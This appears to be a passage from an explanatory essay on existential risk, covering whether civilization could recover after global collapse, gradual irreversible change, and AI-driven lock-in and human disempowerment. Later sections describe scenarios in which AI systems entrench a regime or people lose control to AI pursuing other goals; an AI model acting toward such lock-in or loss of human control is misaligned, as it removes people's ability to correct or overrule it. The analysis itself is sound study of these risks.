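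They also ask how severe a loss must be, and how likely to be permanent, before it counts as existential. Greaves considers some vagueness appropriate because the concept is vague. This is reasonable in philosophy but makes it harder to compare risks. With the earlier values, a dictatorship that has a 20 per cent chance of falling is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90 per cent. Two researchers could agree on every fact about it and still give different estimates of existential risk, so they need to state their thresholds.

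*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's original standard is unnecessarily high and gives a lesser status to disasters that cause mass suffering. Bostrom said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, so using the word does not by itself dismiss the victims. The objection is more serious when the classification guides spending. Cremer and Kemp say that the early approach treated money spent on recoverable catastrophes as largely wasted. Ord allows some spending on them because they can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to separate recoverable catastrophes from existential ones so neatly.

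Getting that separation wrong can be dangerous in both directions. If officials wrongly assume the world would recover from a disaster, they may do too little to prevent it. If they believe everything is at stake, they may accept remedies that create a new permanent danger. Cremer and Kemp's example is Bostrom's argument that preventing some technological catastrophes might require extreme surveillance and policing everywhere. An authoritarian government could take over such a system and use it to stay in power.

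Cremer and Kemp propose studying the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. This would prevent some confusion, since journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia. The separation cannot be complete. Governments must still decide how much to spend on each danger, and Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a precaution is proportionate requires some ethical debate. But geologists and engineers don't need to agree on how bad a permanent loss of industry would be before they study whether survivors could rebuild it.

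## Whether industrial civilization could be rebuilt after a global catastrophe

In Ord's terms, a disaster that killed most people and ended industry everywhere would cause an unrecoverable collapse only if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild. To avoid a permanent loss, enough people have to survive, their descendants have to restore industry, and the new industrial society has to become safe before another disaster destroys it.

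Very few people have spent serious time on this subject, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) explains how to rebuild technology from scratch, helped to supervise Rodriguez's research. She also drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who later wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). Because of these connections, agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

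### Enough survivors

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez judges how likely each of three disasters would be to end in extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling, as after a nuclear war | Very unlikely |
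| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. These are personal judgements, and she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions behind them. In one sentence about the third disaster, she calls extinction "fairly likely", but she says the opposite in her summary and conclusion.

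Much of her argument depends on what she calls the grace period, when survivors can live on leftover food and supplies while they learn to feed themselves. Billions of survivors would use up the stocks within about a year, and she expects many to starve or die fighting over what was left. The 800,000 survivors of the worst disaster would have more food than they could eat before it spoiled, so they would have longer to learn.

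Survivors could still find it hard to learn how to feed themselves. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries, because they did not know how to hunt there. But Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already have many of the skills they would need.

Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. If each of n groups has a chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 5,000, but it rises to 45 per cent if each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

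The low figure assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were also a 5 per cent chance of something that would kill every group, such as cold that ruined crops everywhere, the chance of extinction would be just over 5 per cent, more than 200 times as high. Rodriguez accepts that shared dangers would make her figures too low, but she expects survivors to be scattered across continents and mostly exposed to different droughts and diseases. She is more worried about a disaster that leaves only one habitable region, such as part of Australia.

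Scattering would also make it harder for survivors to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to do so is between 100 and 1,000 people. Bands of ten would therefore have to find one another, and she estimates that each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find the next band. They might avoid each other for fear of infection, though she doubts that every band would do so for a whole generation.

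### Food and a tolerable climate

In a separate draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors' descendants would restore industry. She posted it in 2022 with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. The draft starts from a pessimistic case in which people have lost farming as well as industry.

People began farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects farming to return wherever the climate allows. Survivors could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. With these fertilisers, crop rotation and fairly simple machinery, one farm worker could support five other people, who could then do other work.

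Industrial farming would need mined phosphorus. Rodriguez says supplies would last for centuries, but one reader of her draft replied that miners have taken the easiest deposits first, and that much of the phosphorus farmers used has washed into lakes and oceans. Another reader pointed out that a disaster might destroy the grasses, which include wheat, rice and maize, and argued that without them none of the early farming civilizations could have existed except the one in the Andes. Poor farmers may also be unable to improve their methods, because a village that grows barely enough to eat can't risk a field on a new method, even one that would eventually produce a surplus.

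The danger from a change in climate depends mostly on how long the change lasts. Models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia suggest cooling of 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. Rodriguez thinks farming could continue in places such as New Zealand and that the cooling would end within about ten years. Extreme warming would last far longer, and by 2022 she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote the draft, mainly because warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

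Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, is less confident that farming would return. Modern humans have lived without it for most of their 200,000 years. If farming began because the climate became warm and stable, people could farm again after a collapse under similar conditions, but they are now changing those conditions. If it depended on something else, such as a rare social innovation, a good climate might not be enough.

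### Knowledge in books and in practice

Libraries may preserve technical knowledge even if a society loses its engineers. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear alliances. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Even without industry, readers who learned that germs cause disease could boil their water, wash their hands and treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water.

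Objects left behind would also help. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision metal screw, which machinists use to make more screws, but a survivor might find one in a ruined workshop.

However, people can lose a skill even with examples in front of them. Builders went well over a thousand years without knowing how to make Roman concrete, though the Pantheon was still standing, and people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Rodriguez replies that modern societies have books on almost everything. But a book is a poor substitute for a teacher in surgery or metalwork, where much of the skill comes from practice.

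Small populations are especially likely to lose such skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a craft survives because a few become better. If one apprentice smith in 1,000 surpasses the master, a region that trains 5,000 smiths in a generation will almost certainly produce at least one who does, but a region that trains 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance. A few thousand scattered survivors could therefore lose skills that their grandparents had kept through the disaster, and would have only books to relearn them from.

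### Coal, charcoal and scrap metal

Making steel, brick and cement takes a great deal of heat. Britain got that heat from coal during the first industrial revolution, but miners worldwide have since removed much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez still thinks enough is left. She cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine, an open pit in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850.

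This shows that a lot of coal still lies near the surface, but not that survivors could extract it at close to that rate. The mine depends on enormous machines, and it is in Wyoming, far from any port. People with picks and carts would dig much less coal and struggle to move it. The later the disaster comes, the less coal will be left there.

Charcoal is the main alternative to coal. It burns hotter and comes from trees, which grow back, but it takes a lot of land. If a hectare of woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, and replacing a tonne of coal takes 3 tonnes of wood because making charcoal wastes about half the energy, then matching Britain's 1850 coal output would take roughly 300,000 square kilometres of woodland, more than the area of Great Britain. A world with only 50 million people would have far more forest per person than Victorian Britain did, so charcoal could support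 early industry but would limit its size.

Wind and water could supply some power without fuel. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. Counting all forms of energy, the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the average American about 90,000. A society could run radios and workshops on wind power long before it could build enough windmills to support current European living standards.

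Metals would be easier to find than fuel, because people have already mined and refined so much of them. Survivors could melt down cars and steel beams instead of digging for ore. In the 1980s one machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Jehn notes that refined metal may make up for the loss of easily mined ore. But survivors would still need fuel to melt the scrap.

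Scarce fuel might prevent recovery, not just delay it. Rodriguez represents the combined effect of depleted resources and leftover goods as a change in the speed of recovery, from half as fast to one and a half times as fast. One reader of her draft objected that expensive energy could instead keep economic growth below population growth, so that people never became richer. If population grows by 0.7 per cent a year and cheap coal lets output grow by 1 per cent, income per person doubles in about 230 years. If costly fuel holds output growth to 0.6 per cent, income per person falls. A small difference in the price of fuel would then determine whether recovery is slow or impossible, as a small difference in the loss rate does in a murky lake. Historical evidence cannot settle which view is right, because the only industrial revolution to start without outside examples happened in a country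 with plentiful coal.

### How long a second industrial revolution might take

Historians also disagree about how much the Industrial Revolution depended on luck. Some think a growing market was enough, and that ancient Rome and Song China (960–1279) came close to industrializing. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention. Historians can't tell from a single case how rare that combination is.

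Rodriguez assumes that in a farming society the right conditions for industrialization have the same chance of appearing every year. Her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent chance that it falls between 500 and 30,000. Her pessimistic version assumes the British were lucky and gives an average of 90,000 years. She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilization would change the pace.

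| Influence on the pace | Multiple of the original speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing the average waits by the combined multiples gives 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic version. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, norms and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls her view of these very speculative. Without them, the combined multiple is between 0.5 and 9, so the second industrial revolution might take longer than the first. Her ranges are also for the average wait, and the actual wait could be much longer. If the average is 3,700 years,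 there is a 5 per cent chance of waiting more than 11,000.

She puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent. To get this figure, she compares these waits with the chance of natural extinction, which she estimates at 1 in 870,000 a year from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The shorter history of our own species rules out only rates above about 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of recovery in the pessimistic version falls to between 32 and 93 per cent.

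Both calculations use a constant yearly chance of industrializing, so industry always returns if humanity lasts long enough. This leaves out the possibility that people survive but can never industrialize. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the climate or a lack of fuel makes industry impossible, the chance of recovery is at most 80 per cent, even if recovery would otherwise be quick. The calculations also leave out human-made dangers, such as leftover weapons. Rodriguez's 97 per cent is therefore an estimate that assumes industry would eventually return and gives the chance that no natural cause wipes out humanity before then.

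Jehn estimates recovery times from the pace of past development instead.

| Stage | Rough time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Archaeology of the Near East and past population downturns |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Historical records from 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming |

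The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The evidence for the first stage is especially weak because it comes from the downturns measured by Riris and colleagues, which show how long populations took to regain their numbers, not how long people took to invent farming. All three figures describe how long a successful transition takes under good conditions, not how likely it is. Jehn thinks people would probably return to pre-industrial complexity within a few thousand years, but considers the last step quite uncertain. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years, but it borrowed technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialized, and no such countries would remain after a global collapse.

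Some readers of Rodriguez's draft were much more optimistic. One estimated that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take 200 years, and another expected survivors of most collapses to have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of recovery in mind. Survivors with fuel and a manual could get an old tractor running within weeks, but building new ones would require steelworks, rubber and trade.

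### Repeated collapse

A society that restores industry also regains the ability to make nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Cooper (2022) therefore asks whether civilization would eventually reach safety, even if it collapsed several times first. In Cooper's models, civilization moves between states that include a struggle for survival, pre-industrial life, industry and a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself. It ends either extinct or settled around more than one star, which Cooper treats as lasting safety. Someone who doubts that people will ever leave the solar system could define safety differently, such as by a yearly risk close to zero.

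Each state has a set probability of leading to each of the others. In the simplest model, these probabilities stay the same however often civilization has collapsed, while in the second they depend on the number of earlier collapses. A third model divides the time of perils into years of progress to include smaller setbacks. In Cooper's example, the risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, so a depression that delays progress by ten years reduces the chance of reaching safety without a collapse by about 2 per cent. If a collapse would cut the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4 per cent.

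Cooper does not estimate the main probabilities, but a simpler version shows why they matter. Let q be the chance that a society recovers after a collapse, and s the chance that a recovered society reaches safety before the next one. If V is the chance of eventual success just after a collapse, then:

V = q[s + (1 − s)V], which gives V = qs / (1 − q(1 − s))

With q = 0.9, V is about 82 per cent if s = 0.5 and about 64 per cent if s = 0.2, because with a lower s the society has to recover more times on average before it reaches safety. The chance of a good future is therefore lower than the 90 per cent chance of recovering from a single collapse.

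The part in square brackets is the chance of success for a society that is still intact, and a collapse multiplies it by q. If q is always 0.9, each collapse reduces the chance of success by a tenth of its value, whatever s is, while extinction reduces it to zero.

A collapse is worse if later recoveries are harder. Cooper suggests that the first society to rebuild might use up the remaining coal, and that phosphorus might run out around the second or third rebuilding. The supply of recycled metal would also shrink, since some is lost every time. But people who knew about the earlier collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology, which would raise s, though the table holds s fixed and varies only q.

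| Chance of recovery, q | Success after the first collapse, s = 0.5 | Success after the first collapse, s = 0.2 | Share of the chance of success that the first collapse destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent every time | 82 per cent | 64 per cent | 10 per cent in both cases |
| 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent, then zero | 65 per cent | 33 per cent | 21 or 29 per cent |
| 90 per cent once, then 10 per cent each time | 47 per cent | 20 per cent | 36 or 45 per cent |

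Cooper guesses that, on some plausible assumptions, a collapse would be about as great a loss as extinction. The last row partly supports this, even though the society almost certainly recovers from its first collapse. Most of the loss comes from using up its one good chance to rebuild.

If later recoveries are much harder than the first, saving resources for them may do more good than helping with the first. With s = 0.2 in the last row, making the first recovery certain raises the chance of success only from 20 to 22 per cent. Leaving enough coal to raise the chance of each later recovery from 10 to 50 per cent raises the chance of success to 30 per cent. Cooper also infers that a nuclear war could be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy materials that several later societies could have used. Slow recovery might have an advantage, because after 10,000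 years forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. A society that rebuilt after 500 years would still have to cope with that carbon dioxide.

### A simulation of ten futures

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, assigned numbers to a model of collapse and recovery, partly to work out how often astronomers might be able to detect a distant civilization. They simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. On average, civilization was active 38 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the future.

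The society counts as active whenever it has any resources. In each active year, its technology grows by a fixed amount and its resources shrink by a fixed amount. It collapses when its resources run out, or earlier if a random hazard strikes. It then keeps some of its technology, stays inactive for a number of years and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

We can check the lowest result by hand. The future called "Living with the Land" begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is inactive for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and collapses again 24 years later. By the year 1000 it has had six of these short recoveries and has been active for 384 years, or 38 per cent of the time. Two other futures use up no resources and face no hazards, so they had to score 100 per cent.

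Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, but this is not evidence that real societies would collapse. Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. They chose the values to fit a story about each future. None of the planned delays before recovery is longer than 100 years, while Jehn expects a full recovery to take thousands of years. If the "Living with the Land" future needed 5,000 years to recover, it would still be inactive when the simulation ended, with a score of 24 per cent.

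The simulation cannot produce an unrecoverable collapse, because resources always return after the delay. If they never returned, "Living with the Land" would be active for 240 years and then never again. Its share of active time over 1,000 years would be 24 per cent, the same as with the 5,000-year delay, so this score would not distinguish a very slow recovery from a permanent loss.

Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources that returned usually had the largest effects. They suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards. This result depends on their rule that no invention can add to a society's stock of resources, so a society that draws it down must eventually run out. They acknowledge that fusion or asteroid mining could enlarge a real society's supply. Even under their rules, random hazards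 mattered most in one high-technology, high-risk future.

The fraction of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect in the model because technology does not influence when a society collapses, how long it stays inactive or what resources it has when it restarts. A society that keeps 90 per cent of its technology is therefore active for exactly as long as one that keeps 10 per cent. This result is not an argument against saving technology. Blanco and colleagues still recommend seed vaults and stores of essential knowledge, which they expect to increase the fraction of resources that returns. They may well be right, but they assumed this effect without testing it. To estimate the benefit of a library after a collapse, a model would have to allow people who use the library to recover sooner or find resources that others could not use.

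## Irreversible change without a sudden disaster

A society can also lose the ability to recover without a disaster or collapse. This can happen under sustained pressure, a continuing force such as competition, depletion or dependence that removes the society's options for return. Sienicki and Sienicki include this as a separate term in their sum for existential risk. People can easily overlook it because each step looks manageable.

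Suppose a railway automates its signals while 1,000 of its staff still know how to run the trains by hand. It trains no replacements, and 5 per cent of these people leave each year. Passengers notice nothing, because the automatic signals work well. If running the trains by hand takes at least 200 people, the railway loses that option in the 32nd year, without any accident. It could still recover at that point, because more than 190 experienced people could teach others. Sixty years later, fewer than ten would be left, and after a breakdown they might not have time to teach enough people before the towns along the line ran short of food.

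### Fragility from complexity

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a complete collapse is almost certain. The argument extends Bostrom's scenario in which some future invention devastates civilization by default. In Manheim's version, the danger comes from how many inventions depend on one another, so no single invention has to be dangerous.

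His example is farming. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours if it lost one of these. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and its neighbours need the same ones. If a farm stops working when any of its N parts fails, and each part has an independent chance F of failing in a year, the farm's chance of failing that year is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. The table uses an F of 1 per cent.

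| Parts the farm needs | Chance of failure without backups | Chance of failure with a backup for every part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 20 | 18 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |

A farm with 100 parts and a backup for each is safer than one with three parts and no backups, so a complex system is not necessarily fragile. But backups help this much only if they fail independently. Carmakers found in 2011 that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same Japanese factory, which a tsunami had shut down. Manheim also expects companies to spend too little on backups, because a company that fails can lose only what it owns, while its customers and their customers bear the rest of the damage.

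Fragility becomes hard to reverse when older, safer systems are no longer available. Companies throw away old equipment, and techniques disappear when the workers who knew them leave. A flaw may stay hidden through several generations of technology, so engineers have to go back four or five versions to find a safe one. If they cannot rebuild that version before the failure spreads, the change becomes irreversible. Manheim describes this threshold but does not establish where it lies for any real system.

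Manheim also says the hypothesis would fail if new technology made every critical system more robust, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of backups, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses in advance. Computer networks are already an exception because engineers designed them to tolerate faults, although only the faults they expected. Moderate spending on safety could even make matters worse, since rarer failures give engineers more time to build on an unsafe design before they discover the problem. The argument gives good reason to look for shared suppliers and keep old equipment working. It gives weaker support to the claim that collapse is inevitable, which assumes that every future society will keep underinvesting. A collapse would be permanent only if the survivors could not rebuild, and Manheim does not examine whether they could.

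### Competition that punishes restraint

Competition may prevent people from preparing for a danger even when they see it coming. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author warns that the full model could easily be wrong, illustrates this with a sleeping monster that will destroy humanity in about 200 years. The evidence for the monster is excellent and the defences are affordable, but the author still expects humanity to fail, because leaders who pay for defences will lose ground to leaders who spend the money on growth, weapons or popular programmes. The post calls this "extinctive pressure".

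Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends more on safety and grows by 2.5 per cent. After a century, the cautious country's share of their combined output has fallen from 50 to 38 per cent, and after five centuries it is 8 per cent. The two governments could agree at any time to split the cost of safety, and the cautious country's share would then stop falling. But the longer they wait, the less the cautious country can offer or threaten in negotiations.

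The point of no return in this argument is extinction itself. People might still have been able to agree on restraint a year earlier. The argument therefore explains why a society might drift towards danger, but it does not show that the society loses the ability to turn back before extinction.

As an exception, the post allows that competition rewards caution when disasters are frequent and mild, because people who prepare for them then do better than people who don't. Riris and colleagues' finding that populations with frequent downturns recovered better would fit this, unless it is a product of how they calculated frequency. The author thinks the worst threats are too rare and too severe for anyone to learn from them in this way. However, a rule that binds all competitors can change what competition rewards without a disaster, because no one then loses by obeying it.

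### Skills and institutions that decay

The railway lost its skills because nobody used them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how skills can start to disappear before a machine has taken over any work. If people expect AI to do a job soon, students stop training for it and companies stop paying for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. If 10 per cent of the railway's experienced staff left each year because they saw no future in the work, it would lose the ability to run trains by hand in the 16th year instead of the 32nd.

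Institutions can decay in a similar way. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, politicians still hold office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections continue, yet after a generation few people may be able to govern without the AI systems' help.

A society passes the point of no return when rebuilding a lost skill would take longer than people can manage without the service it provides. That point depends on the size of the society's stocks, the number of people who can teach the skill, and how hard it is to learn. No one has measured this point for the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. They list the thresholds beyond which people critically lose influence as a question for future research.

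Dependence does not always mean permanent loss. A modern city depends on electricity, but its residents can change supplier, vote for new rules or build another power station. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule the system, a way to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if all realistic ways of restoring human influence also disappear.

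### Regimes that might not fall

A dictatorship can deliberately remove the means of reversing it. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, examines how long a dictatorship might last. In a preview of the argument on Econlib (2005), he wrote that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. If freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders have contact with them or fall behind, and this contact may weaken the leaders' commitment. He therefore feared any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave the regime without rivals.

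In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who want a world government to protect them from catastrophes could create the greater danger of totalitarianism.

A hypothetical dictatorship shows why both succession and rivals matter. It changes leader every 25 years, and each change has a 20 per cent chance of ending it. Each year, rival states have a 1 per cent chance of ending it, and all other causes together have a 0.01 per cent chance.

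| Threats the regime still faces | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Succession, rivals and other causes | About 1 in 190 million |
| Rivals and other causes | About 1 in 26,000 |
| Succession and other causes | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Other causes only | 90 per cent |

A regime that both solved the problem of succession and defeated every rival would probably last, but doing only one would achieve little. People who doubt that any regime could be permanent often cite the fall of past ones, which is good evidence about dictatorships with rivals and mortal leaders but little evidence about one with neither.

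Such a regime would be difficult to establish. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, it would first have to dominate a large part of the world, through conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate competitors abroad and resistance at home. The table starts after the regime has done all this, so the last row is not the chance that a permanent dictatorship will arise.

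### How AI could preserve a regime

Lock-in is a state of society that remains extremely hard to change for a very long time. Mild forms are common. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled a dispute between rival gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Changing the gauge today is still possible, but it would require rebuilding the tracks and the trains.

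*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a far more extreme form. It defines lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future, so human extinction counts as well. *What is lock-in?* also quotes a definition that does not require uncertainty to fall, only that a property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time.

Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It has three premises:

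- An institution could store detailed values as digital data, with many copies and automatic correction of errors, so that they would not change over time.
- AGI systems could carry out those values faithfully, without the private ambitions of human officials.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, no one else could overthrow it.

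They conclude that the institution could then pursue its values for at least millions of years, unless it encountered a stronger alien civilization. They argue that this is feasible, without claiming that it is likely.

If they are right, AI could remove the forces that ended earlier regimes. A ruler's death would matter less if AI systems continued to apply the ruler's values. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can ignore orders, but a regime with automated police and administrators would not need their cooperation.

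The AI systems might still drift from their original values as they learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting old copies for important decisions or having many systems vote. If each of five systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a wrong judgement, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. But if any experience that misleads one misleads all five, the chance stays at 1 per cent. An institution could avoid unfamiliar experiences by banning some kinds of philosophy or halting technological progress, but this might leave it unable to survive later dangers.

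The claim of permanence depends most on the third premise. Perfectly copying a regime's values keeps its aims the same but does not stop a rival from defeating it. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need its chance of collapse each year to be below about 1 in 10 million. We cannot show from history that any institution is that safe, so the conclusion rests on reasoning about what a dominant power could do.

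The second premise is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the values their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues warn that even if the premise is false, people could permanently lose control to AI that pursued other goals if companies kept building more capable systems anyway.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no dictator or AI system tries to take it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems directly when they vote or choose what to buy, and indirectly because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought.

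If AI replaces human labour, people lose much of the influence that labour gives them. Companies and governments face pressure to adopt AI because competitors that use it work faster and at lower cost. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on persuading governments and the public to allow it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to get food.

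Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. These governments depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. A government that protected people from economic change by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a generous income might be in the same position. Its citizens would be comfortable but more dependent on the state, and they could no longer put pressure on it by striking or refusing to pay tax.

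The claim of permanence depends partly on the premise that these systems would no longer need people. In the past, even brutal governments needed soldiers, workers and officials, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit, which explains why people would lose influence. To argue that people could never regain it, Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that automated surveillance and policing would be strong enough to prevent protests and revolts. They do not claim that the world has reached this stage, and say that people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions or taxing income from AI.

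Jedlička objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs may organise, and governments may change course when voters are angry. Suppose AI adoption adds 3 percentage points a year to the share of a country's decisions made by machines, while opponents reverse 5 per cent of the existing share each year. The share stops rising at 60 per cent, where the two effects balance. If automated policing weakens the opponents and they reverse only 3 per cent, the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is, which neither paper measures.

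Historical resistance to machines gives mixed support to Jedlička. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. These revolts show that people may fight a technology that threatens their living, but they don't show that such resistance will succeed. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. American screenwriters, for example, have already gone on strike to demand rules on AI.

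A stronger objection is that countries may take different paths. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. A country that kept human institutions working could later help others restore theirs, as France helped restart the Spanish grid. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that restraint might weaken such a country's economy, so the countries whose people have the least influence would end up with the most power. Permanent worldwide disempowerment would therefore require competition to overcome restraint in almost every country.

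### Gradual damage that ends in a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, but there the gradual damage does end in a disaster. Many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment, weaken society and make one another worse. Then an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

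By 2040 in Kasirzadeh's example, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos have destroyed much of the public's trust. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. As in a lake that stays clear while phosphorus builds up in its mud, the damage accumulates long before the visible change.

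This argument also holds only if the collapse is permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies collapsed without ending civilization, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that the survivors' descendants could never rebuild.

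Kasirzadeh does not establish a point of no return either. Kasirzadeh says that expert judgement, continuous monitoring and other kinds of evidence would help to set a critical threshold, but leaves evaluating thresholds to other work.

The two scenarios of gradual harm require different precautions. Backup power stations and food stores would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where essential systems fail. They would do little in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, where the systems keep working but no longer depend on people.

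### Whether AI companies could still stop

AI companies already depend heavily on AI for their own work. Their engineers use it to write much of their code, including code for developing new models.

Some of these companies have promised to stop if the work becomes too dangerous. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework (2025) it would halt development of a model with capabilities at the most dangerous level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

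Such a promise helps only if the company can keep it despite competition. Even a company that kept it might be unable to return to how it worked before, because its engineers can keep using older models after it stops training a new one. It could test this by having some teams work without AI for a month, much as grid operators can test whether a power station can start without outside electricity.

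Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, another AI company, had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition can therefore lead a company to keep developing AI even when it is able to stop.

### Permanent changes that people want

Irreversibility is not always harmful. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a vaccination campaign. Keeping an option open is valuable only if someone might have a good reason to use it, and hardly anyone would want smallpox epidemics to return.

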